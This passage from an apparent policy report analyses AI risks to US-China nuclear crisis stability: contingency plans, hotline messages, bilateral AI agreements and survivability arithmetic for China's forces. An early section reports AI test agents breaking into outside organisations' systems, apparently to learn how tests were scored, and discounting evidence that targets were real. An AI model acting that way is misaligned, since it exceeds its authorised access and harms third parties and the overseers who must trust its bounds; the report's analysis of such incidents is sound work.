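A better forecast of Beijing's response might have persuaded a commander to ask for more evidence, but it would not have revealed the mistake. The plan should also have required someone who had not worked on the report to check its main claim against the original manifest and intercepts before any aircraft took off. There was probably time, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours. The check would be harder if the ship were about to reach port.

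Schuler reports that the American armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence even when it is outside the nuclear command system. The ship report created false confidence because its familiar format made a chatbot's guess look like normal intelligence.

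If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have had to explain that it had seized a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Beijing might not have believed this, just as it refused to believe that outdated maps had caused the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade.

### A plan for an American AI agent in a Chinese network

An American AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, could break into a Chinese network without anyone in Washington ordering it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, as Biddle notes. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August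 2026). Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by AI models. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the outside systems were real. None of the disclosed cases involved a Chinese military network, but an agent that mistakes a real company for a simulated one could make the same mistake about a Chinese telecoms provider.

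Suppose an American company discovers that a test agent has spent nine hours on a server in eastern China. The server belongs to a civilian telecoms provider, but American intelligence thinks the provider may also carry messages for a PLA regional command. American officials do not know whether those messages concern nuclear forces or whether China has noticed the intrusion.

#### What Beijing might believe

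Beijing would have at least four plausible explanations. Each would probably lead it to act differently, which gives American planners something to watch for.

| Explanation | Why Beijing might believe it | Indicators that it does |
|---|---|---|
| A test went wrong | American companies have admitted similar break-ins | Chinese engineers ask for logs; military activity stays normal |
| The United States was spying | Intelligence agencies break into foreign networks | China accuses a named American agency, expels diplomats or searches other networks for the same intruder |
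| The United States was preparing an attack | Disabling command networks would be a sensible first step in a war | Commanders switch to backup communications; mobile missile launchers disperse; submarines leave port together |
| Someone else used an American model | Customers can misuse commercial models | China asks the company for customer records or opens a criminal investigation |

The last explanation has a precedent. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked actor used Anthropic's Claude models to compile targeting material on the US Navy. Beijing could also change its mind, for instance if it first suspected spying and then saw American bombers approaching.

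The table omits two likely Chinese actions because planners would learn very little from them. China would probably disconnect the server whatever it believed, and its foreign ministry might protest in every case.

#### The first hour

The clock starts when the company finds the agent.

| Minutes | Action | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Stop the agent, cut its internet access and preserve its logs | The company's security officer, without asking Washington |
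| 10–25 | Tell the Pentagon and the White House; ask the National Security Agency and Cyber Command whether they are operating in the same network | Duty officers |
| 15–30 | Postpone bomber flights near China, missile tests and cyber operations against Chinese command networks for 48 hours | The regional commander for flights; the defence secretary for the rest |
| 25–45 | Have a person compare the company's account with the original logs | A government cyber specialist who did not write the account |
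| 45–60 | Complete the prepared message and send it by two routes | The defence secretary, after informing the president |

The company must not send another program into the Chinese server to clean up. That would be a second intrusion, and deleting the agent's files could look like an attempt to hide evidence.

American intelligence agencies have to check their operations before Washington denies government involvement. If Washington says that no American agency is in the network and Chinese engineers then find evidence of one, Beijing will have little reason to believe the rest of the message. If the check is incomplete after an hour, the message should not mention whether the government was involved.

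The list of postponed activities shouldn't include defensive patrols or missile warning, because China could still attack during an AI accident or might use the confusion to test American forces. Only the president should be able to order a change in nuclear readiness, since China might see such a change as proof that the intrusion was part of an attack.

The prepared message could read: "An American company has found that a program it was testing entered a computer at the address below. The company has stopped the program. We do not yet know everything it did. We will send its activity records within six hours." The message gives Chinese engineers something they can compare with their own logs. It does not mention the PLA, because naming it would reveal what American intelligence knows about the network.

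Some American officials would object to warning China about the intrusion, because China may not have noticed it and a warning would help secure a network that American spies might want to enter later. But if China found the agent on its own during a crisis, Washington's silence would make an accident look like an attack. Disclosure is the better default when a network may serve military command. The president should decide on exceptions before an incident, when no agency is trying to protect a particular operation.

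#### If Beijing does not reply

China's silence would not mean that it had accepted the explanation. Chinese officials might still be examining the server or be afraid to tell their superiors, or Beijing might have decided not to answer, as it has with some hotline calls. Silence would therefore be a poor reason to raise American readiness.

After an hour without a reply, the embassy delivers the same text by hand. After six hours, Washington sends the promised records whether or not Beijing has answered, and the company offers them to China's national computer emergency team. After 24 hours, the defence secretary reviews the postponed activities. If the indicators of a feared attack are absent, the activities can resume one at a time, starting with those furthest from China.

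If launchers disperse while Beijing stays silent, the president should try to reach Xi directly, and the postponements should continue. American commanders can protect their forces by moving ships out of port or aircraft to other bases, but they should avoid moving bombers towards China. The American message should now acknowledge the dispersal and name the American activities that have stopped, because repeating that the agent was an accident would no longer address Beijing's apparent fear.

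### How these plans fail

A plan can fail if it covers only one Chinese response. Planners who expect a protest might have no instructions for what to do if China detains an American AI company's employees in Shanghai. Detaining them would be a plausible way to put pressure on Washington, since Beijing punished the South Korean company Lotte over the American THAAD missile defense system. A plan should include instructions for each response that is reasonably likely, and for any unlikely one that would be disastrous if nobody was ready.

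Indicators can also be too vague. China's reported high alert in October 2020 was not enough to show how much Beijing feared a surprise attack. The alert seemed to reflect such a fear, but Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing military institute, told the South China Morning Post that the PLA needed higher readiness to deal with the growing number of American ships and aircraft. Both explanations could have been true.

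Planners can identify a weak indicator with a small calculation, even using invented numbers. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that Beijing sees the AI agent as preparation for an attack. If Beijing is 90 per cent likely to protest whatever it believes, a protest leaves the estimate at 5 per cent. If Beijing would disperse launchers 40 per cent of the time when it feared an attack and 5 per cent of the time otherwise, a dispersal raises the estimate to about 30 per cent. Beijing would still probably not see the agent as preparation for an attack, but a 30 per cent chance is more than enough to justify postponing a bomber flight.

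A reassurance can fail because a government planning a surprise attack would send the same one. Milley's offer to call Li first had this weakness. AI may also make Beijing doubt that the message is genuine. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, warned in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that simple AI tools were eroding leaders' confidence in digital information. Sending the message by two routes helps show that it came from Washington, but not that it is true. Beijing is more likely to believe a claim that its engineers can check in their own logs, or a promise to postpone flights, which it can check by radar.

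## Using hotlines and agreements with Beijing

During a crisis, each government acts on its prediction of what the other intends, which may be wrong. Washington can correct a mistaken prediction in Beijing by explaining an American action that looks threatening, and the reply may reveal what Chinese leaders fear. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were going to investigate. Soviet officers who detected them might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

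A specific reply on a hotline can also greatly change an American estimate of whether Beijing fears an attack. In an example with invented numbers, Chinese launchers have dispersed after an AI accident, and American planners think there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing fears an attack. If Chinese officers would ask about American bombers 20 per cent of the time when they feared an attack and 2 per cent of the time otherwise, that question would raise the estimate to 81 per cent. Planners would learn much less from an unanswered call, because Beijing might well stay silent either way. If it would do so 70 per cent of the time when it feared an attack and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, silence would raise the estimate only to 33 per cent.

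Planners who rely on a hotline have to forecast whether a Chinese officer will accept the message, how long it will take to reach someone who can stop a Chinese response, and whether that person will believe it. In October 2020 Beijing received an American reassurance and made it public, but Milley's call still took eight days to arrange.

### What the two governments have agreed

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement that did not define human control or provide a way to check it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, describes it as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

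Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Before the first round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI that month during trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

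The governments announced the results separately after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
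| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but most specialists use it for systems far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese version does not use it. An American official who took the term in the specialists' sense might decide that the agreement did not cover an ordinary chatbot's mistake, such as the false report about a Chinese ship, while a Chinese official would probably expect a warning. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to disclose.

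China's separate summary of the leaders' meeting included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, sees this as an echo of the 2024 statement. The new sentence covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer because it does not identify any decision that a person has to make.

Another promise from the same visit may matter more in a nuclear crisis. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Economic officials, who have no command over missiles or bombers, have so far handled the AI channel.

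### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi's more general call for the two countries to keep AI under human control, and presents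 this as his view rather than a joint commitment.

Until the governments publish a text of the agreement on military AI, planners should treat it as one American official's description. That description is imprecise. Bessent referred first to "any" military decision and then only to "major" ones. He also said that humans should be involved, which is weaker than requiring human control. An officer who approved 40 targets in a minute would be involved, but the software would have made most of the choices.

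It is unclear whether officials held a formal session of the AI dialogue in November. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese summary mentions one or describes any decision about the incident channel. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

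Several Chinese bodies could plausibly run the channel. The foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry's arms control department is now formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons. He Lifeng's trade officials handled the September consultations. None of these bodies controls the PLA, so whichever one received a warning about a military incident would have to pass it to the Central Military Commission. Washington has a similar problem, since the Treasury has led its side of the talks and no single American agency is responsible for AI arms control.

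Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). Planners therefore cannot use this dialogue yet.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University have proposed rules that would make these agreements more specific. Both take part in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. They published their recommendations shortly before the September summit. According to AsiaOne, neither government had publicly endorsed them as of that month.

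Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

Her rule would reduce the risk of an accidental attack, but a human could still order a deliberate one. The rule could also make an accident harder to explain. If Washington had promised that only people could start such attacks, Chinese officers who found an American program in a nuclear network would have more reason to think that someone had sent it. The rule would also have to cover companies, whose test agents caused the accidental break-ins disclosed in 2026. And where China uses the same equipment for nuclear and conventional messages,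 a program probably wouldn't recognise a nuclear network and so couldn't avoid it.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines. AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and the two countries should also protect energy, finance and healthcare. But in his 2025 article with Ding Yi, he doubted that either government could verify promises about military AI. His red lines might still be useful without verification, because commanders could write them into their own rules and a government that had accepted them would find it harder to justify a violation.

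He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. For example, they could specify that an officer must see the original sensor data as well as the software's conclusion, have enough time to reject that conclusion, and be able to stop the system after approving an action. Ballistic missiles could not meet the last condition because nobody can recall them after launch, so a useful definition would need different conditions for different weapons.

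Jiang's last proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an action was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. But if programs can exchange attacks faster than people can intervene, as Jiang fears, a call cannot stop the first exchange and can only help prevent further escalation. The hotline would work better alongside a rule that software may block an intruder automatically but may not strike back without a person's approval.

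### Would anyone in Beijing answer?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would help much. In a January 2026 article for War on the Rocks, quoted by AsiaOne, she argued that Chinese officials avoid contact with Washington until their leaders have settled on a response, which might take days or longer. Junior officers have little power to act on their own. If she is right, Chinese officials are least likely to talk in the first hours of a crisis, when an explanation would be most valuable.

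Her main example is the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

That explanation suggests that slow decision-making was only part of the problem. By the time the ministry made its statement, someone had decided that China would not talk. Planners need to distinguish a delay from a refusal, because they can allow for a delay by starting early, but a refusal is a political response that may last for weeks.

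The balloon is also an imperfect guide to an American AI accident. In 2023 Chinese officials would have had to explain their own balloon and discuss its destruction, whereas after an American accident they would only have to listen to Washington's explanation. Freeman's argument is stronger for an accident caused by Chinese software, because Washington would then need answers from people who were not yet allowed to give them.

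A written message avoids part of her objection, because it can reach the leadership while they are still deciding what to do, even if a defence minister refuses to take a telephone call. The original American-Soviet hotline used teleprinters, partly so that leaders could translate and consider a message before replying. But a frightened junior officer might hold a written message back or summarise it badly.

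Others argue that regular contact would make officials more willing to use a channel. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology call for a "habit of talking". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, expects limited results but told ThePrint that jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important start.

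Regular contact could address Freeman's objection if the two governments used it to approve routine replies in advance. A Chinese duty officer could then write "received at 04:05" without waiting for the leadership. The two sides could also exchange a test message every month and record how long each reply took. If Chinese officers answered 11 of 12 tests within half an hour, planners would know that the equipment and procedures worked, but not whether the leadership would allow an answer during a crisis over Taiwan.

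The Geneva channel for AI talks, opened in 2024, did not survive the change of American administration. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, whereas Washington saw them mainly as a specialised way to manage risk. If Beijing still sees AI talks mainly as a sign of good relations, it could suspend them over an unrelated dispute.

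### How far the Cold War comparison holds

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and incident channel should be seen as confidence-building measures. They include no enforcement or verification, and they would not limit either country's AI. Their modest scope probably made them easier to accept. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, yet he agreed to the channel. Lonergan thinks the history of American-Soviet measures can help predict what the new ones might achieve, although the politics and technology are now different.

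The closest model is the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk. Neither government had to prove that an incident was accidental, so an AI channel could be useful even without verification.

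The comparison is weaker when a notice concerns something the other side cannot see. In 1988 the superpowers agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours in advance. Satellites and radars could confirm that a missile had left the stated area, so each accurate notice gave the recipient some reason to trust the next one. If Washington announced an update to its targeting software, Chinese satellite images would show the same buildings and antennas before and after. Beijing couldn't tell whether the notice was accurate, so it would have little reason to trust the next one.

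China could observe an intrusion into its own network, but it could not verify that an AI had acted without orders. American activity records that matched those on the Chinese servers would show what the program did, but someone could still have given it an instruction in another system or deleted one from the files. A company could make tampering easier to detect by regularly depositing a digital fingerprint of its records with a neutral body, since records changed later would no longer match it. This would still not prove that the records were complete.

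The timing of a confession may therefore be better evidence than its content. Suppose Beijing initially thinks accident and espionage are equally likely. If Washington would report 60 per cent of accidents before China noticed them but only 5 per cent of spying operations, an early report should raise Beijing's estimate of an accident to 92 per cent. Once China has found the program, Washington has an incentive to call it an accident either way. If it would do so 90 per cent of the time after an accident and 70 per cent after an exposed spying operation, that claim should raise the estimate only to 56 per cent. These figures are also invented, but an early report is stronger evidence of an accident because a spy who warns the target gives up access to the network.

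Political conditions were also more favourable to some of the Cold War measures. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, and they kept reviewing them regularly in the early 1980s, when relations were poor. The United States and China have held similar maritime talks since 1998, but Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024. China has also resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. A weaker power may see secrecy as protection, so American planners shouldn't expect China to disclose as much about its AI as the Soviet Union eventually disclosed about its missiles.

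### One message and its possible misreadings

Suppose AI software that defends an American military network mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack. At 03:12 GMT it disables three computers in Chengdu, one of which carries messages for the PLA. No officer ordered this particular action, but an officer had approved software that could act without asking. Washington could send the following message:

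"At 03:12 GMT, American software that protects one of our military networks disabled the computers at the three addresses below. We stopped the software at 03:40. We have found no order from any person for this action, and we are still checking. The steps for restoring the computers are below. We will write again by 07:00, whether or not you reply. Please confirm only that you have received this message."

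| Part of the message | Why Washington would include it | How Beijing might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and addresses | Chinese engineers can check them | The United States had mapped the network for an attack |
| Stopped at 03:40 | It shows that the action is over | Washington let the attack run for 28 minutes |
| No order found | It separates an accident from a decision | American commanders have lost control of their forces |
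| Steps for restoring the computers | An attacker would be unlikely to help | The instructions contain another attack |
| Next message by 07:00 | It gives Beijing a reason to wait | Washington wants to delay retaliation until a larger attack is ready |
| Request for confirmation | A duty officer can answer without a political decision | Washington is checking whether the attack cut PLA communications |

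Better drafting can reduce some of these risks. The restoration steps should be in plain text that a Chinese engineer can read, because the PLA is unlikely to run an American program after such an incident. The message should avoid the word "unauthorised", since an officer had authorised the software and Beijing might take the word to mean a mutiny. It should also avoid mentioning nuclear weapons, since that might reveal what American intelligence knows about the computers.

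Wording alone won't remove the suspicion that Washington is playing for time. American commanders would have to support the message with restraint that China can observe, such as keeping bombers away from its coast at least until the second message. The second message also has to arrive by 07:00, even if investigators have learned nothing new, because a missed deadline would make the first message look like a trick.

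Until the two governments decide who runs the AI channel, American officials should send the same numbered text through the existing military hotline and the embassy in Beijing. If the wording differed, Chinese officials could suspect a cover story. The two governments could also use the AI dialogue to agree on English and Chinese versions of such messages in advance, which would be easier than agreeing on a general definition of human control.

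American officials should also practise receiving such a message. If PLA software disabled a ground station for American warning satellites and Beijing sent the same text, Washington would have no better way to prove the outage was an accident. The contingency plan should specify how long American commanders would wait for the second message and which defensive steps they could take in the meantime.

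## Assessing the risk to strategic stability

How long a government can spend investigating an ambiguous warning depends partly on what it would lose by waiting. China's leaders could take that time if their country could still retaliate after an American attack, but they would see any delay as dangerous if they believed that AI had helped the United States find most of their missiles. An assessment of crisis stability therefore starts with how many Chinese weapons might survive a first strike.

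### China's forces by basing

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assigns 601 warheads to China's operational forces. They are based as follows.

| Basing | Launchers | Warheads | The attacker's main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B silos | 320 | 150 | Destroying many hardened targets at once |
| DF-5 silos | 23 | 71 | The same, but each DF-5B carries up to five warheads |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles | 132 | 188 | Finding the launchers and keeping track of them |
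| Mobile DF-26 regional missiles | 300 | 100 | Telling nuclear launchers from conventional ones |
| Submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | 72 | Finding those at sea |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | Striking before they take off |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) places the DF-31B silos in three fields, at Hami (120 silos), Yumen (110) and Yulin (90). The Federation of American Scientists cites Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of these silos with missiles and will eventually have about 50 modernised DF-5 silos.

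China keeps most of its nuclear warheads in storage, at a central complex run from the city of Baoji and at smaller regional sites. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 were with its operational forces in January 2026. An attacker who achieved complete surprise could therefore aim at a limited number of storage sites instead of hundreds of launchers. In a crisis, China would probably move warheads out to the missiles. That would make the warheads much harder to destroy, but Washington might see the move as preparation to fire.

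The submarines are also less secure than one might assume from their total of 72 missiles. American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda that one submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. If only one is at sea, an enemy that finds and sinks it destroys all 12 missiles that were out of port. The longer range of the newer JL-3 missile gives the submarines some protection. In July 2026 China fired what Kristensen and colleagues believe was an older JL-2 more than 7,200 kilometres, which is too short a distance to reach the continental United States from waters near China. The JL-3, which has replaced the JL-2 on deployed submarines, can fly at least 9,000 kilometres. A submarine carrying it can reach parts of the American mainland from waters near China, without passing through a strait that an enemy is watching.

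### What survivability studies have found

A country can protect its missiles by hardening or hiding them. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons are undermining hardening and better sensors are undermining concealment. By their calculation, an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and more than 74 per cent by 2017. For a submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent.

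Outsiders don't know how hard China's silos are. If they are about as hard as the ones in that calculation, two warheads per silo, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, would leave 4 per cent of the 320 silos intact, or about 13. Two of the 1985 submarine warheads per silo would have left about 265. Better guidance and fuses account for that change, so China's silos would be vulnerable to a large American attack even without modern AI.

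AI could still reduce the number of warheads needed to attack China's new silos. China has about 150 warheads for its 320 new silos, and an attacker who cannot tell which silos are armed would have to target all of them, using 640 warheads at two per silo. Software that recognised the vehicles and guards that accompany a warhead could, in principle, identify the armed silos and reduce the number needed to 300.

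Lieber and Press concede in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their argument, that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. Their example of such a search was North Korea, and China's territory is about 80 times as large. Li Bin has judged that American attempts to track Chinese mobile launchers with radar satellites would be uncertain at best.

Long and Green, two American scholars who studied the history of these hunts, think most analysts exaggerate their difficulty. They write that during and after the Cold War, the United States developed substantial means of tracking submarines and mobile missiles, with more success than other scholars have recognised. Their evidence counters the idea that a country can make itself safe just by putting its missiles on trucks. But success against Soviet forces doesn't show how well the United States could track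 every Chinese launcher at once, as a disarming strike would require.

Success in tracking mobile missiles may not last. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. A program trained on the roads, vehicles and radio practices that Chinese crews use now might lose track of many launchers once the crews changed them, and the attacker might not find out until the attack.

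The newest work on detecting submarines is fairly reassuring for China. According to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the seas are still far from transparent because of physical limits, despite progress in AI. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves over short distances, so navies depend heavily on sound. Software can pick a faint noise out of a recording only if the noise reached the microphone.

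None of these studies settles how many surviving nuclear weapons China needs for deterrence. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. Yet China did not rush to build more missiles, and Wu concludes that its standard for effective deterrence was very low. *Certainty of Uncertainty*, an earlier article by Wu, explains the logic behind that standard. China relied on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an enemy could never be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon.

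Wu's latest case is from 2010, before China built its new silos, so the force he describes is no longer a guide to what would survive a first strike. His point about standards matters more. A chapter in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to frighten an attacker. If they are right, AI would have to make a first strike almost perfect before it weakened deterrence.

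### How close to perfect is 95 per cent?

If an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. At least three survive about 88 per cent of the time.

If an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 37 per cent. Raising the attacker's success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 makes total success about 60 times as likely. For China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.1 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher one.

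Even 0.95 is hard to reach, because the attacker must find each launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and then destroy it. If software finds 99 per cent of the launchers but the other two steps each work 90 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only about 80 per cent of them. A program's detection rate is therefore of little use in assessing a first strike without estimates for the other two steps.

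Mobile launchers are hard to track because they can drive away. In the 30 minutes that a missile takes to arrive from the United States, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. If one warhead destroys launchers within five kilometres, covering that area takes at least 16 warheads. Continuous tracking could reduce that to one, but only if the weapon can change course late in its flight or is launched from nearby. AI tracking would thus threaten China most when combined with aircraft, steerable gliders or missiles based in Asia.

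### Failures that affect every launcher

The calculation above assumes that one launcher's fate has no effect on another's. That assumption fails if an attacker disables the network that carries launch orders, because launchers that survive may never receive an order to fire.

Suppose an attack on the command network has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the whole force from retaliating, and that otherwise the 0.95 calculation holds. Reporting only the average number of launchers able to retaliate would then greatly understate the danger. That average falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance that none can retaliate rises about 18-fold, from 0.6 to 10.5 per cent.

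A successful attack on a warhead storage site could also disarm many launchers at once, for example if half of them draw their warheads from one regional site. AI could help an attacker search a command network for flaws or recognise a warhead convoy leaving a tunnel. China can reduce its launchers' dependence on the command network by adding backup communications and letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with Beijing. The second measure would make a disarming strike less attractive, but it would also increase the risk of an unauthorised launch.

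A single failure that affects many strikes at once can also protect China. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 20 per cent chance that jamming blinds its sensors, in which case half of the launchers survive. The possibility of jamming raises the average number of survivors from one to almost 11 and lowers the chance that none survives from 37 to 29 per cent. An American president would have to worry that software which had worked in every test would fail in a real attack.

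### When the fear is mistaken

American and Chinese leaders could react very differently to the same estimate. If a president heard that a first strike had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would survive to retaliate, perhaps against an American city, even without counting silos and submarines. Few presidents would accept that risk. A Chinese leader who heard the same estimate would learn that a mobile force built over decades might be reduced to a single launcher in half an hour.

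Beijing's estimate may also be wrong, as it probably was about the radar in South Korea. If Chinese analysts think a program would leave China with one launcher when it would really leave 20, China's leaders may disperse their forces early, delegate authority or prepare to launch on warning. The concern about AI tracking that Stanciuc describes among military researchers could therefore affect stability whether or not the tracking works.

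Washington cannot easily correct such an error. Chinese analysts would learn how to hide launchers from the program if they were shown its failures, but keeping the failures secret leaves the fear in place. American officials can make the opposite mistake if they conclude from a contractor's test results that a first strike would work.

### How suspicion changes the meaning of an alarm

The credibility of a missile warning depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, analysts combine these figures with the prior, the probability they gave to an attack that day before the alarm.

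With a prior of 1 in 10,000, ten million days would include 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The other 9,999,000 days would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

The answer is very different if the prior is 1 in 100. Over 100,000 days there would be 1,000 attacks, with 990 correct alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm from the same equipment would then have a 91 per cent chance of being correct.

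Before any alarm, a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each day is a high estimate, since it adds up to about 3.6 per cent a year. In calm times a better figure might be 1 in a million, and only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would then be real. But a government that distrusts its rival might put the chance at 1 in 100 for a few days. In October 2020, Chinese officials believed that Washington might be planning an attack. If their warning system had raised a false alarm then, they would have had much more reason to believe it than in an ordinary month. An AI accident in a Chinese network could therefore contribute to a nuclear war without damaging any weapon, by making officials think an attack was more likely before any alarm sounded.

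Crises also make false alarms more frequent, because more missiles fly, jamming increases and crews are tired. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 50 while the prior was 1 in 100, only a third of alarms would be real. Officers who still trusted the peacetime rate would think an alarm had a 91 per cent chance of being real.

#### The decision to launch

Leaders considering launch on warning have to compare the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake (L) with what they would lose by waiting if the attack is real (G). Launching looks worthwhile only when the probability of a real attack exceeds L / (L + G).

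If a mistaken launch would be 20 times as bad as losing weapons by waiting, leaders would need to be about 95 per cent sure of an attack to justify launching, and an alarm that made them 91 per cent sure wouldn't be enough. If they believe that AI tracking would leave them almost nothing to retaliate with, waiting looks worse. If a mistaken launch is then only 5 times as bad as waiting, the threshold falls to about 83 per cent, and the same alarm is enough. Fear of American AI can therefore make an attack seem more likely and also make delay seem more dangerous. Real leaders wouldn't do this calculation, but the same pressures would affect their judgement.

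At present China could launch very few weapons on warning, because few of its missiles seem to have warheads. That could change quickly if it permanently armed the missiles in its new silos. A warning system that averages one false alarm every 1,000 days has a 31 per cent chance of at least one in any year, so an armed force relying on warning would, over time, have to get through many false alarms without launching.

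#### What screening software would change

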